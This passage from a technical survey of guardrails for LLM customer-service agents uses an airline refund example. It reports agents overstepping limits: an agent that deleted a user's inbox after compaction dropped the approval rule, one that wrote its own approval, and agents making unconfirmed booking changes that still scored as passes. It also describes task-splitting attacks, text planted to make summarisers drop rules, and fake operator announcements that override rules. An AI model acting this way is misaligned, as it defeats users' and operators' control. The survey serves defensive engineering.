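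Pramod and colleagues define this kind of splitting formally. A user with a forbidden goal h makes a series of requests q₁, …, qₖ such that

q₁, …, qₖ together achieve h, but no single qᵢ does

In their conversations, k ranged from 3 to 13, with a median of 7. Splitting defeats a matcher that compares words, because none of the requests resembles h. It also defeats a matcher that compares the effect of each request, because no single request has a forbidden effect. For example, if the airline lets business-class passengers cancel freely, the customer could pay for an upgrade at turn 9 and cancel at turn 12. The first request only gets the customer a better seat, and the second complies with the rules for business class.

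The harness can catch this if it keeps a copy of the reservation from the time of the refusal. Before each change, code can check whether that change, combined with all the earlier ones, would refund the fare for a ticket that began as basic economy. The airline then has to decide whether a paid upgrade should make the ticket refundable, since some customers upgrade for reasons other than getting a refund.

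Code can do this for changes to a database, but a split request may also involve information or promises. For those cases, researchers have built detectors that follow the user's intent across turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) combines three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its original subject, how much sensitive information the model has revealed, and whether the model is refusing less often. With the default weights, the combination had an AUC of about 0.60 on eight-turn conversations and 0.52 on a broader set of attacks. The best weights the researchers found, which put 95% on the decline in refusals and none on the change of subject, raised the AUC on the broader set to 0.78. This makes sense for the airline too, since a customer who asks five times for the same refund never changes the subject.

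Trained detectors do better. Albrethsen and colleagues at the security company Highflame built one that converts each message into a vector and updates a running summary of the user's intent. On 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations, it caught 83% of the attacks, after 4.2 turns on average, and 86% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the harmless conversations. The attacks and the harmless conversations came largely from different datasets, so some of this success may reflect differences in subject or style.

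Detecting that a task has been divided is easier than telling when it becomes harmful. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, the monitors that judged actions raised their first flag between the first harmful step and the end of the task in only 33% to 50% of harmful conversations. Most of the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm. At the airline, this would be like flagging a customer for asking about upgrade prices.

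### Attackers and ordinary customers both ask again

A detector that notices repetition also has to judge what it means. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) treat repeated requests mainly as a warning sign. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a short assessment of the conversation before each reply. The model first looks for 11 signs of manipulation, including "task-splitting" and "refusal-exploitation", in which the user uses an earlier refusal or concession to press for the same harmful goal. It then rates an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation, each from 1 to 10, and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline. Its instructions describe persistent rewording after refusals as strong evidence of an attack, even if the latest message is milder.

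Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, attackers succeeded against TRACE in 14.5% of cases, compared with 31.4% for the next-best defence and 74.9% for the original model. TRACE still complied fully with 93.3% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, about the same as the original model, while the next-best defence complied with 53.1%. During attacks, TRACE found at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of conversations at turn 1 and in 85% by turn 7. The rate stayed close to zero in harmless conversations.

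The results cover all 11 signs together, so they don't show how much the label for exploiting a refusal contributes. TRACE is also a retrained model, not a scaffold, and it was tested on harmful content instead of company rules. A user who keeps rewording a request for weapon instructions is more suspicious than one who keeps asking for a refund. A judge could still be prompted to weigh two readings, "the customer is repeating a refused request" and "the customer has given a new reason to reconsider".

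In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models, using 398 requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as asking how to imitate a celebrity's account for a marketing course. For each purpose, they wrote a checklist of the information the user needed. The models' first replies supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of that information. By the end of conversations in which the user clarified the purpose, the models had supplied between 37.0% and 75.2%.

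Replies supplied 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than the model's average reply when users explained their purpose, and 14.9 points more when users asked again with the purpose included. When users only objected or reworded the request, replies supplied 7.1 points less than average. A matcher that treats every repeated request as an attack would therefore block the messages that help legitimate users most.

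However, explanations also led models to give harmful replies. Between the first reply and the end of the conversation, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose by 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 55.6 points for Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of the rise is expected, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to reply harmfully. But the models could not check the explanations, and a user with bad intentions could have written the same ones.

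An airline is in a better position, because its policy determines which explanations matter and its database can confirm many of them. Losing a job explains why a customer wants a refund but doesn't entitle them to one, whereas "I did buy insurance" is a claim about a fact the rule depends on. The matcher should therefore report both whether the customer is seeking the refused effect and whether the message contains a claim about such a fact.

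### Why many flags will be wrong

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when repeats are rare. Suppose an airline receives 10,000 customer messages, of which 300 repeat a refused request. A detector with 90% recall would flag 270 of the repeats. If it also wrongly flagged 3% of the other 9,700 messages, it would raise 291 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

- It flags 0.90 × 300 = 270 repeats and misses 30.
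- It flags 0.03 × 9,700 = 291 innocent messages.

Only 270 of the 561 flags are correct, or 48%. This share is the detector's precision. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and a proportion p of messages that are repeats, the general formula is

precision = r × p / [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

If the false-alarm rate were 10%, the limit Pramod and colleagues allowed, precision would fall to 22%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.3% of innocent messages.

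For this reason, a high score on a balanced test can be misleading. Attacks made up 21% of the conversations in the DeepContext test. If they made up 3%, and the detector's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would fall from 86% to about 42%. The paper's headline measure, the F1 score, combines precision with recall, so it also depends on the proportion of attacks. Because of this, Pramod and colleagues avoided F1 and reported recall at a fixed limit on false alarms.

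The harness can easily raise the matcher's precision by running it only in conversations that already have a ledger entry, since a message can't repeat a refusal that hasn't happened. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 messages come after a refusal, including all 300 repeats. With the same error rates, the matcher wrongly flags 0.03 × 700 = 21 messages, and its precision is 93%. Innocent messages in these conversations may be harder to classify, since many concern the same booking, but even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, precision would be 79%.

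### What to do after a match

A match should prompt the harness to check whether the answer has changed. If every match led to an automatic refusal, the harness would refuse all 291 innocent messages in the first calculation, including questions about baggage or seats. It would also wrongly refuse some of the 270 correctly matched requests, because a customer can repeat a request after the facts have changed.

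The harness should instead test the entry's reopening condition against the current booking and flight. If the airline has cancelled the flight, the customer who wrote "refund my ticket, since you cancelled the flight" gets a fresh decision, even though the message closely resembles the refused one. If the customer claims to have insurance but the booking shows none, the agent can ask for a policy number for the harness to look up. Otherwise, the harness inserts the entry as usual.

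With this design, a false match leads only to a database lookup and perhaps an irrelevant note in the context. When the matcher misses a repeat, as it does 30 times in the example, the agent has only the policy and the conversation to guide it, so the harness should still check every cancellation, credit and voucher before the tool runs.

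## Summarising the conversation without losing the rules

A harness can use a summary in two ways. It can add a recap to the context and keep the full conversation, so that the model sees the main points together before it replies. It can also replace the older messages with the summary, which is called compaction. Omitting a rule from a recap does little harm because the rule is still in the history, but compaction removes anything in the older messages that the summary omits.

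### Recaps

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested recaps on tasks with no rules to follow. The researchers split complete instructions, such as a maths problem or a request for code, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the whole instruction at once. When all the pieces came in one message, the models kept 95% of their performance, so spreading the information over several turns caused most of the loss.

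The researchers then tried two repairs. The first, a recap, added a final user message that repeated everything the user had said. The second, a "snowball", repeated all the earlier pieces in every new message. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| Model | Whole instruction at once | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | With a final recap | With a snowball |
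|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half of the lost points, while the snowball recovered 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The researchers call the recap unrealistic, because a harness can't know which message will be the last. *MT-OSC* (2026) raises the same objection and proposes condensing the history as the conversation goes on. The objection matters less for an airline, whose harness can add the recap when the agent calls the cancellation tool.

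In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) repeated the experiment with ten models that looked up documents before answering. Revealing a question bit by bit lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average when the system searched with everything the user had said so far. Repeating the earlier turns nearly closed the gap, but only for some of the search systems.

Neither experiment measured whether a model kept to a rule. The simulated users had useful information to pass on, but repeating the user's words could backfire when the user wants something forbidden. By turn 15, a snowball of the airline customer's messages would repeat five requests for a refund and every argument made for them. A recap meant to protect the policy should contain the decision and the reasons for it, which the harness can take from the refusal ledger.

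### How a summary loses a rule

The harness usually starts compaction when the history H reaches a set share α of the model's limit L:

tokens(H) ≥ α × L

In most coding agents α is about 0.90 to 0.95.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the summaries of a 100,000-token history averaged 1/182 of its length, and that summaries hardly grew with the conversation. One summariser wrote 672 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 for one of 100,000. In a long conversation, a one-sentence rule therefore has to share nearly the same space with ten times as much material.

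Suppose the system prompt contains the airline's refund policy, and at turn 3 the booking tool returned a condition specific to this fare: "Promotional fare. Do not convert to travel credit." The agent could lose that condition as follows.

1. At turn 3, the tool result enters the history. The agent reads it and refuses both a refund and a credit.
2. By turn 14, the customer has asked about other flights, and long lists of results have brought the history to its limit.
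3. The harness asks a model to summarise the conversation so that the agent can continue. A typical prompt asks for the current state, the next steps and anything learned.
4. The model writes: "Customer holds reservation K7Q2MD, has lost their job and wants the fare back. No suitable alternative flights. Next step: resolve the refund request."
5. The harness deletes the old messages. At turn 15, the customer asks for travel credit, and the context no longer contains the condition that forbids it.
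6. At the next compaction, the model summarises the summary. The condition can't come back unless the agent looks up the fare again.

Each statement in step 4 is accurate and helps the agent continue. The fare condition was neither progress nor a next step, so the model left it out. The summary also turned a refused request into an open one, which could make a violation more likely than if the agent had never seen the condition. In Chen's experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the forbidden action in 37% of episodes when it had never received the rule, and in 59% when it had received the rule and lost it in compaction. Chen attributes the increase to the summary presenting the pending task as normal business. With 27 episodes in each group, though, the difference could be due to chance.

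### How often agents then break the rule

Chen built nine scenarios in which a rule appears early in the conversation, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some routine tasks, the user asks for what the rule forbids and supplies everything needed to do it, and a program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Chen ran seven models through 1,323 of these episodes, under conditions that included no rule, a rule in the full history, and a rule followed by compaction.

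No model broke a rule that was in the full conversation history. After the history was summarised once, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For five of the models, a separate judge model checked whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Some of these episodes contained text planted to make the summariser drop the rule, so an attacker can manipulate an agent through its summaries.

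The effect of compaction depended heavily on where the rule came from. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in a preserved system message, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rule was a user's instruction, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and by 33 when a tool had returned it, as with the fare condition.

Compaction also raised violations by 50 points for five company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for four general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The summaries may not have preserved the norms any better, since models often refuse such requests because of their training, whether or not the rule is in their context. But models don't learn company-specific rules from training, such as an airline's policy of not converting promotional fares into credit.

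Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using only the company rules. The table shows the violation rate in percent, with 15 episodes in each cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

With summaries by GLM, every agent followed the rule fairly well. GLM itself broke the rule in more than half of the episodes when it worked from another model's summary, so its apparent reliability came from how it summarised. The average violation rate ranged from 9% to 60% depending on the summariser, and from 29% to 55% depending on the agent. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent, which goes a little too far, since Claude broke the rule much less often than DeepSeek did with the same DeepSeek summaries. An operator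 that tests only the model that talks to customers could still miss the main source of violations.

These rates depend on the settings, and Chen chose a tight word limit for the summaries. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also raised violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. The summariser from LangMem, a widely available memory library, did not prevent the problem, and violations with it reached 95% for DeepSeek and 70% for GLM.

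Deleting old messages without summarising them led to more violations than summarising them (38% against 26%). Cutting the middle of the history and keeping both ends led to none, but only because the rule was in the first message. The fare condition from turn 3 would survive such a cut only if the harness kept at least the first three turns.

### Instructions from users

Wang and colleagues studied a related problem, the loss of a user's standing instructions, such as "don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They wrote 15 of these and placed each in the first message of long histories taken from ordinary chats, sessions with tools and research sessions. The compaction methods preserved an average of 17% of the instructions.

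That average combines very different results. Two of the eight set-ups shortened the conversation without writing a summary (one kept the last five turns, the other deleted less informative words), and they preserved almost nothing. Without them the average is 23%. The best result was 98%, for GPT-5.4 mini in research sessions, with a prompt that reserved a section of the summary for constraints and preferences. The same model with the same prompt preserved 7% in ordinary chats.

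The chats were an unusually hard test because the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations end to end to reach 100,000 tokens. A summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired, even though it began with "For the rest of this session". An airline conversation mostly stays on one subject, so its summary should lose fewer instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions preserved 81% of the users' 269 constraints.

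Wang and colleagues also explicitly told the summariser to preserve every user constraint, which raised retention on the chats from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. In the sessions with tools, one summariser preserved 36% of instructions from the first message and 80% of those from the last. Calling an instruction important helped, and so did repeating it, although most of the benefit of repetition came within the first ten repeats. A fare condition that a tool returns only once, early in the session and in neutral wording, has none of these advantages.

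### Why ordinary benchmarks hide the loss

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* suggests why developers could overlook this. The researchers ran agents on three sets of long technical tasks and forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold.

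Summarising preserved the agents' scores better than it preserved the rules. In one of these benchmarks, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, although the summary prompt specifically asked for constraints that should persist. The average number of rules missing per summary ranged from 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

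A benchmark score can't show this loss, because an agent can finish the task without the rules. It can reread its files on disk to find out what it has built and what remains, but the rules were only in the context. In the real coding sessions, summaries likewise dropped 6% of the users' descriptions of what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their limits on what the agent could touch.

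An airline agent is in a similar position. It may appear to work well after compaction because it can retrieve the booking again. But unless the harness has stored them outside the conversation, the agent can't look up its own refusal or the customer's request not to change the return flight.

The evidence that these losses lead to violations is weaker in ordinary work than in Chen's scenarios. Among constraints from the coding sessions that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 it had preserved (19%). With so few cases, a gap this small doesn't establish a difference. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again, whereas the airline customer keeps returning to the refund rule.

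### Pinning and extraction

Even explicit instructions to the summariser work unreliably, so Chen proposes preserving the rules without relying on it, as do Wang and colleagues. In Chen's version, called pinning, the harness copies the rules into a separate store when they first appear. It summarises the rest of the conversation as usual, adds the stored rules word for word after the summary, and checks that they are still there after each later compaction.

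Pinning reduced violations from 30% to 0% across the seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning also worked when the harness pinned 15 irrelevant rules alongside the relevant one. On permitted versions of the same tasks, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase below the limit, agents completed 99% of the actions with a pinned rule and 90% with the rule in the ordinary history, so pinning did not make them too cautious.

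The rules were already identified for Chen's harness, but in a live conversation they have to be found. Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to look for them in each user message as it arrives. The model also receives the agent's previous message, to interpret phrases like "do that from now on", and the list of constraints found so far, to avoid duplicates. It predicts whether each instruction would still apply if the user changed the subject several turns later. When it predicts that one would, it adds a one-sentence version to the list, with a short quotation as evidence. After compaction, their harness appends the list to the summary.

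This extractor captured 90% to 95% of the instructions, depending on the source of the conversations. Its task is easier than the summariser's because it reads one message at a time, answers a single question and doesn't have to save space. The instructions in the test were also easier to identify because each began by stating that it applied to the rest of the session. The percentages don't measure whether the extractor also wrongly recorded ordinary requests as permanent.

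An airline would have to adapt the design, because the extractor reads only what the user writes. It would miss the fare condition, which came from a tool, and the agent's refusal. These are easier to capture, because the harness can pin the relevant field of the tool result and the open entries in the refusal ledger without a model interpreting anything. As with the ledger, the harness should not pin facts that can change, such as the flight's status, but look them up again after each compaction. The customer's instructions belong in a separate list that can restrict what the agent does but never add to what the policy permits.

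After compaction at turn 14, the context would contain the system prompt, the summary, the current fare condition, the ledger entry and the last few messages in full. Because the harness inserts the pinned text itself, a simple text comparison can confirm that it is there.

### Present but not obeyed

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, reported losing control of an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for approval, which had worked on a small test inbox. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, relates Yue's account that the agent deleted an entire inbox without asking first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "it lost my original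 instruction" (quoted by Willison).

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and a mailbox of 460 emails. A simulated user asked for suggestions and added "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, and the user then wrote only something like "keep going". The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, for 100 sessions. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 of the sessions afterwards.

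The instruction survived in only 5 of the 20 summaries, which accounts for 25 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing and in 2 of the 25 where it was present. The overall rate has two parts:

P(deletion) = P(missing) × P(deletion if missing) + P(present) × P(deletion if present)

= 0.75 × 28/75 + 0.25 × 2/25 = 0.28 + 0.02 = 0.30

Pinning can prevent only the violations caused by missing rules. To see what would remain, the researchers reran the same 100 continuations with the instruction restated in the first message after compaction. Agents still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it. Another asked the user for confirmation but called the deletion tool in the same reply, and went on to delete eight emails.

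These 13 failures don't contradict Chen's 0%. Each of Chen's episodes ended with one tool call, so the agent had a single chance to break the rule, shortly after reading it. The mailbox sessions could continue until the context again passed 100,000 tokens, and the restated instruction may have lost influence as text built up after it. In at least one session, the summary had also described the job as deleting promotional mail and spam. Restating the instruction doesn't correct that description, so the agent is left with two accounts of its task. The airline's harness should therefore correct a summary line like "Next step: resolve the refund request" as well as pin the rule that forbids the refund.

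Another of Wang and colleagues' tests shows how much position matters even when nothing is missing. They gave gpt-oss-120b a choice between an action that followed the user's instruction and one that broke it. In long sessions with tools, it chose correctly 46.1% of the time with no instruction, and 98.4% of the time when the instruction came right after a summary. To express how much of that possible improvement a method preserves, they define

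effective retention = (c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀)

where c is the rate of correct choices with the method, c₀ the rate with no instruction and c₁ the rate with the instruction at the end. For their best open-weight summariser, this gives (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 28%, although 36% of its summaries contained the instruction.

With the full history and no compaction, the model chose correctly 65.1% of the time. The same formula gives (65.1 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 36%, so an instruction at the start of a 100,000-token history had about a third of the effect it had at the end of a short context. With this model, compacting the history and then adding the rule back worked much better than never compacting. The difference may be smaller for stronger models, but the result supports placing pinned rules after the summary and inserting them again as the conversation grows.

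Chen found two further limits to pinning. First, the harness can only pin a rule that someone has stated. If the airline's agents are supposed to infer from past cases that bereaved customers get more leeway, there is no sentence to copy. Second, as Chen points out, the model receives real and fake operator announcements as the same kind of text. When a recent message posing as an operator's announcement declared the pinned rules out of date, agents broke them in 17% of episodes. Labelling the rules as the operator's own, which no message in the conversation could override, reduced this to 10%.

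Preventing the remaining failures requires a control that doesn't depend on what the model reads. In the mailbox test, the deletion tool ran whenever the agent called it. If the tool had required the user to press a button first, no agent could have deleted an email without approval, whatever its summary contained.

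## Programming the permitted paths of a conversation

A confirmation button on a tool protects only one action, but an operator can also program the order of steps in a whole conversation. For example, the program can allow a refund only after a check of the booking. A language model still interprets what the customer writes, but ordinary code determines the next step.

### NeMo Guardrails

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA that sits between the user and the model. Developers write its rails in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python-like syntax. The 2023 version had topical rails, which guided the dialogue, and execution rails, which ran custom code such as a fact check. NVIDIA's later documentation, *Guardrails Process*, distinguishes five kinds of rail by what they act on. The table lists them with a possible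 use for each at the airline.

| Rail | What it acts on | Possible use at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message, before the model answers it | Mask a credit card number |
| Dialogue | The course of the conversation | Send every refund request through a check of the booking |
| Retrieval | Passages fetched from a knowledge base | Discard last year's fare rules |
| Execution | Tool calls and their results | Reject the cancellation of a ticket that doesn't qualify |
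| Output | The finished reply | Block a reply that promises a refund |

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output rails as the most common. Dialogue rails are the most relevant when a customer keeps making the same request, because they can handle it the same way at every turn.

A dialogue rail works with intents. An intent is a short standard label for what a message means, such as "request refund" (NVIDIA's term is "canonical form"). The developer lists example messages for each intent and writes flows, which are sequences of steps that begin with an intent. A flow for the airline could look like this, in the syntax of NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*:

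```
define user request refund
  "I want my money back for this ticket"
  "Cancel my booking and refund the fare"
  "Credit me the fare"

define bot refuse refund
  "This ticket doesn't meet the conditions for a refund."

define flow refund request
  user request refund
  $eligible = execute check_refund_conditions
  if $eligible
    bot ask to confirm refund
  else
    bot refuse refund
```

The airline's developers would write `check_refund_conditions` as an ordinary function that reads the booking record. Suppose the customer writes at turn 3, "Can I get my money back for this flight?" The toolkit then goes through the three stages in NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*:

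1. It searches the developer's examples for the five most similar to the message and puts them in a prompt. The model answers with the intent "request refund".
2. The refund flow begins with that intent, so it takes priority over anything the model might suggest. The function finds that the ticket meets none of the conditions, and returns false.
3. The flow calls for "refuse refund". The developer has fixed the wording of that message, so the customer receives exactly that sentence.

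The model only labelled the message, and code made the decision. The code would decide the same way at turns 6, 9 and 12, however moving the customer's story was, as long as the model recognised those messages as refund requests.

At turn 15 the customer writes, "Your colleague on the phone said this would be taken care of. Can you sort it out?" The message doesn't mention money or a ticket, and the model labels it "follow up on a call". The toolkit doesn't restrict the model to the developer's list of intents, so it accepts this label even though no flow begins with it. The toolkit then prompts the model to choose the next step, with the five most similar flows as examples, and prompts it again to write the reply. The model might choose "honour earlier promise" and write that the refund is on its way, even though the function that checks the booking never ran.

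Rebedea and colleagues included this fallback to make the toolkit more flexible. Their example is a travel assistant with a flow for booking bus tickets, from which the model can work out a similar flow for a customer who wants a flight. Such improvisation helps when the developer forgot to describe a service, but it undermines a prohibition. The airline could put an execution rail on the cancellation tool, which would block the payment but would not stop the agent from promising it. It could also replace the toolkit's default fallback, as NVIDIA's documentation allows, and answer every unrecognised message with a clarifying question. That would prevent improvised replies but make the agent less useful for requests that nobody foresaw.

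### How often the program takes the right path

Rebedea and colleagues tested the intent stage on 231 messages to a bank, covering 77 intents. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, produced exactly the right label for 77% of the messages. Accuracy fell to 65% with three examples per intent and 50% with one. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 38%, largely because it made up its own labels. When the toolkit replaced each label with a sufficiently similar one from the developer's list, accuracy rose to 73% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% for text-davinci-003.

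A persistent customer has several chances to get past even a fairly accurate intent stage. If the model labels each message correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it recognises all five of the airline customer's requests is p⁵. For p = 0.82 that is 0.37, so at least one request would probably bypass the flow. For p = 0.98 it is 0.90. The risk may be lower in practice because these models are old, 77 banking intents are harder to tell apart than a handful of airline ones, and a misread message doesn't always lead to a concession. But if the customer rewords the request each time, those versions may be harder to classify than the test messages.

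Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have tested Colang independently. In *CoDial*, Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate flowcharts into Colang programs and ran them on STAR, a collection of conversations in which people playing the assistant followed a flowchart for each of 24 tasks. They report an F1 score of 96.3 for the toolkit's intent detection, but their programs used this feature only to detect greetings.

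Their more informative results are for whole programs, which chose the same next action as the human assistant 60.1% of the time. When the researchers removed the coded logic and had the model choose from a simplified flowchart instead, agreement fell to 47.0%. The programs' calls to outside services were correct 74.9% of the time. For about a quarter of the actions, the coded logic produced nothing, so the model chose the action and was correct in 52.1% of those cases. Swapping GPT-4o-mini for a newer reasoning model hardly changed overall accuracy. Some of the disagreements are probably not mistakes, since the human assistants were inconsistent about when to say goodbye or decline a request.

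Similarly, *A Practical Approach for Building Production-Grade Conversational Agents with Workflow Graphs* (2025) reports that guiding an agent with a graph of permitted steps raised the share of turns in which it chose the correct tool and arguments by 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. Coded paths seem to help agents that are trying to follow their rules, but neither study included customers who argued for something forbidden. Rebedea and colleagues advise against using their toolkit alone where possible, especially for safety rules.

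### Extra calls and delay

A message that fits a flow can need fewer model calls. In NVIDIA's tutorial, a greeting that matched a flow with a fixed reply needed one call, which took 0.48 seconds and 524 tokens. A general question with no matching flow or fixed reply needed three calls, which took 1.79 seconds and 1,374 tokens. The refund request at turn 3 would resemble the greeting, apart from the database lookup, and the misread request at turn 15 would resemble the question. Rebedea and colleagues estimated that the toolkit has about three times the delay and cost of an ordinary call. Developers can now have the model predict all three stages in one call. They can also choose the intent by sentence similarity alone, but this brings back the errors of similarity matching.

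Other researchers have mostly measured input and output rails. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, ran a 14-billion-parameter model on a single Apple computer. A request that passed both rails required three calls in sequence to check the input, answer the request and check the output. The median delay was 14.14 seconds, compared with 0.31 seconds without the toolkit. The call without the toolkit only had to return a short verdict, so the ratio exaggerates how much the rails slow a reply, but few customers would wait 14 seconds for each one.

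Faster models reduce the delay. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured an average of 0.7 to 1.0 seconds per response for the toolkit with GPT-4o-mini. In NVIDIA's own test, *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, adding checks by small specialised models raised the average from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds. NVIDIA also has an engine that runs such checks in parallel, but an airline that depends on flows can't use it because the engine rejects any configuration with dialogue rails, according to NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*.

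### CALM: the model issues commands

The software company Rasa separates understanding from business rules more strictly. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's system, CALM, in which the model turns each message into a short list of commands from a fixed set. The commands include starting a flow, filling in a value, asking for clarification and requesting a human. A program validates the commands and runs the flow. For example, "I want to transfer $55 to John" becomes three commands: start the transfer flow, set the recipient to John and set the amount to 55.

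If the model misreads the airline customer's message at turn 15, it may start the wrong flow or give a stock reply, but it can't create a new path to a refund. Its commands can't remove or alter a flow that is already running. Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that a malicious user cannot override the business logic. That is true of the steps, but not of the information they use. If the refund flow asks the customer "Do you have insurance?" and the model records a false "yes", the program will follow the wrong branch, so the flow should read that value from the booking instead.

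In Rasa's own test, CALM passed 95.8% of 71 conversations and an older intent-based system passed 47.9%. The developers used the same 71 conversations to guide their work on both systems. The tests varied the course of the conversation rather than the customer's wording, so they provide little evidence about misread messages. CALM's replies are fixed templates by default, but Rasa offers an optional step in which a model rephrases them. The airline should leave that step off for refusals, because rephrasing may change the exact meaning.

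A model also interprets the customer's consent. Rasa's example flow for a money transfer ends by asking for confirmation, and the model converts the answer to true or false. If a customer replies "just do it", the model determines whether that counts as confirmation.

### Concordat: withholding the tool

Most agents rely on the model even more heavily for this rule. In τ-bench, the airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking, but the tools for making changes are available to the agent from the start. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested a harness that withholds those tools until the customer has agreed.

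Concordat is a Python library that treats a conversation as a set of states. If δ is the table of permitted moves, the tools available in state s are

allowed(s) = {a : δ(s, a) is defined}

Before each model call, the harness works out this set and sends the model only those tools. If the model calls another tool anyway, the harness returns an error instead of running it. For the test, Sikaroudi used two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". The agent could look things up in both but could change the database only in "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the conversation to "confirmed", and any other message moved it back to "chatting".

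With cooperative customers, Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the confirmation rule without any help. Sikaroudi therefore had the simulated customers resist the first request to confirm each change, saying things like "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking". They would say yes if the agent asked again, so an agent that did could still complete every task. The table shows the results under this pressure. Each run is one attempt at one airline task.

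| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

In one gpt-4.1 conversation, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and answered the agent's summary with the impatient line. The standard agent created a new booking the customer hadn't asked for, then changed the original. The Concordat agent asked for a clear yes, received it and made only the correct change.

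Concordat's violation counts were certain to be zero, because Sikaroudi counted violations with the same test for "yes" that controlled the tools. The standard agent's failures are therefore the informative result. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the flagged changes, and in 47 cases the customer had clearly not confirmed anything. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead", and accepting that as consent would lower the gpt-4.1 figure from 13 tasks to 12.

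Most of these violations did not lower the benchmark's own score. In the first of the three Haiku runs under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks, because the database ended up as the customer wanted.

The effect on task success is less certain. With Haiku, the standard agent alone passed 13 runs and the Concordat agent alone passed 6, mostly because the latter transferred customers who wouldn't say yes to a person. If the two agents were equally good, each of these 19 runs would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

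p = 2 × [C(19, 13) + C(19, 14) + … + C(19, 19)] / 2¹⁹ = 0.17

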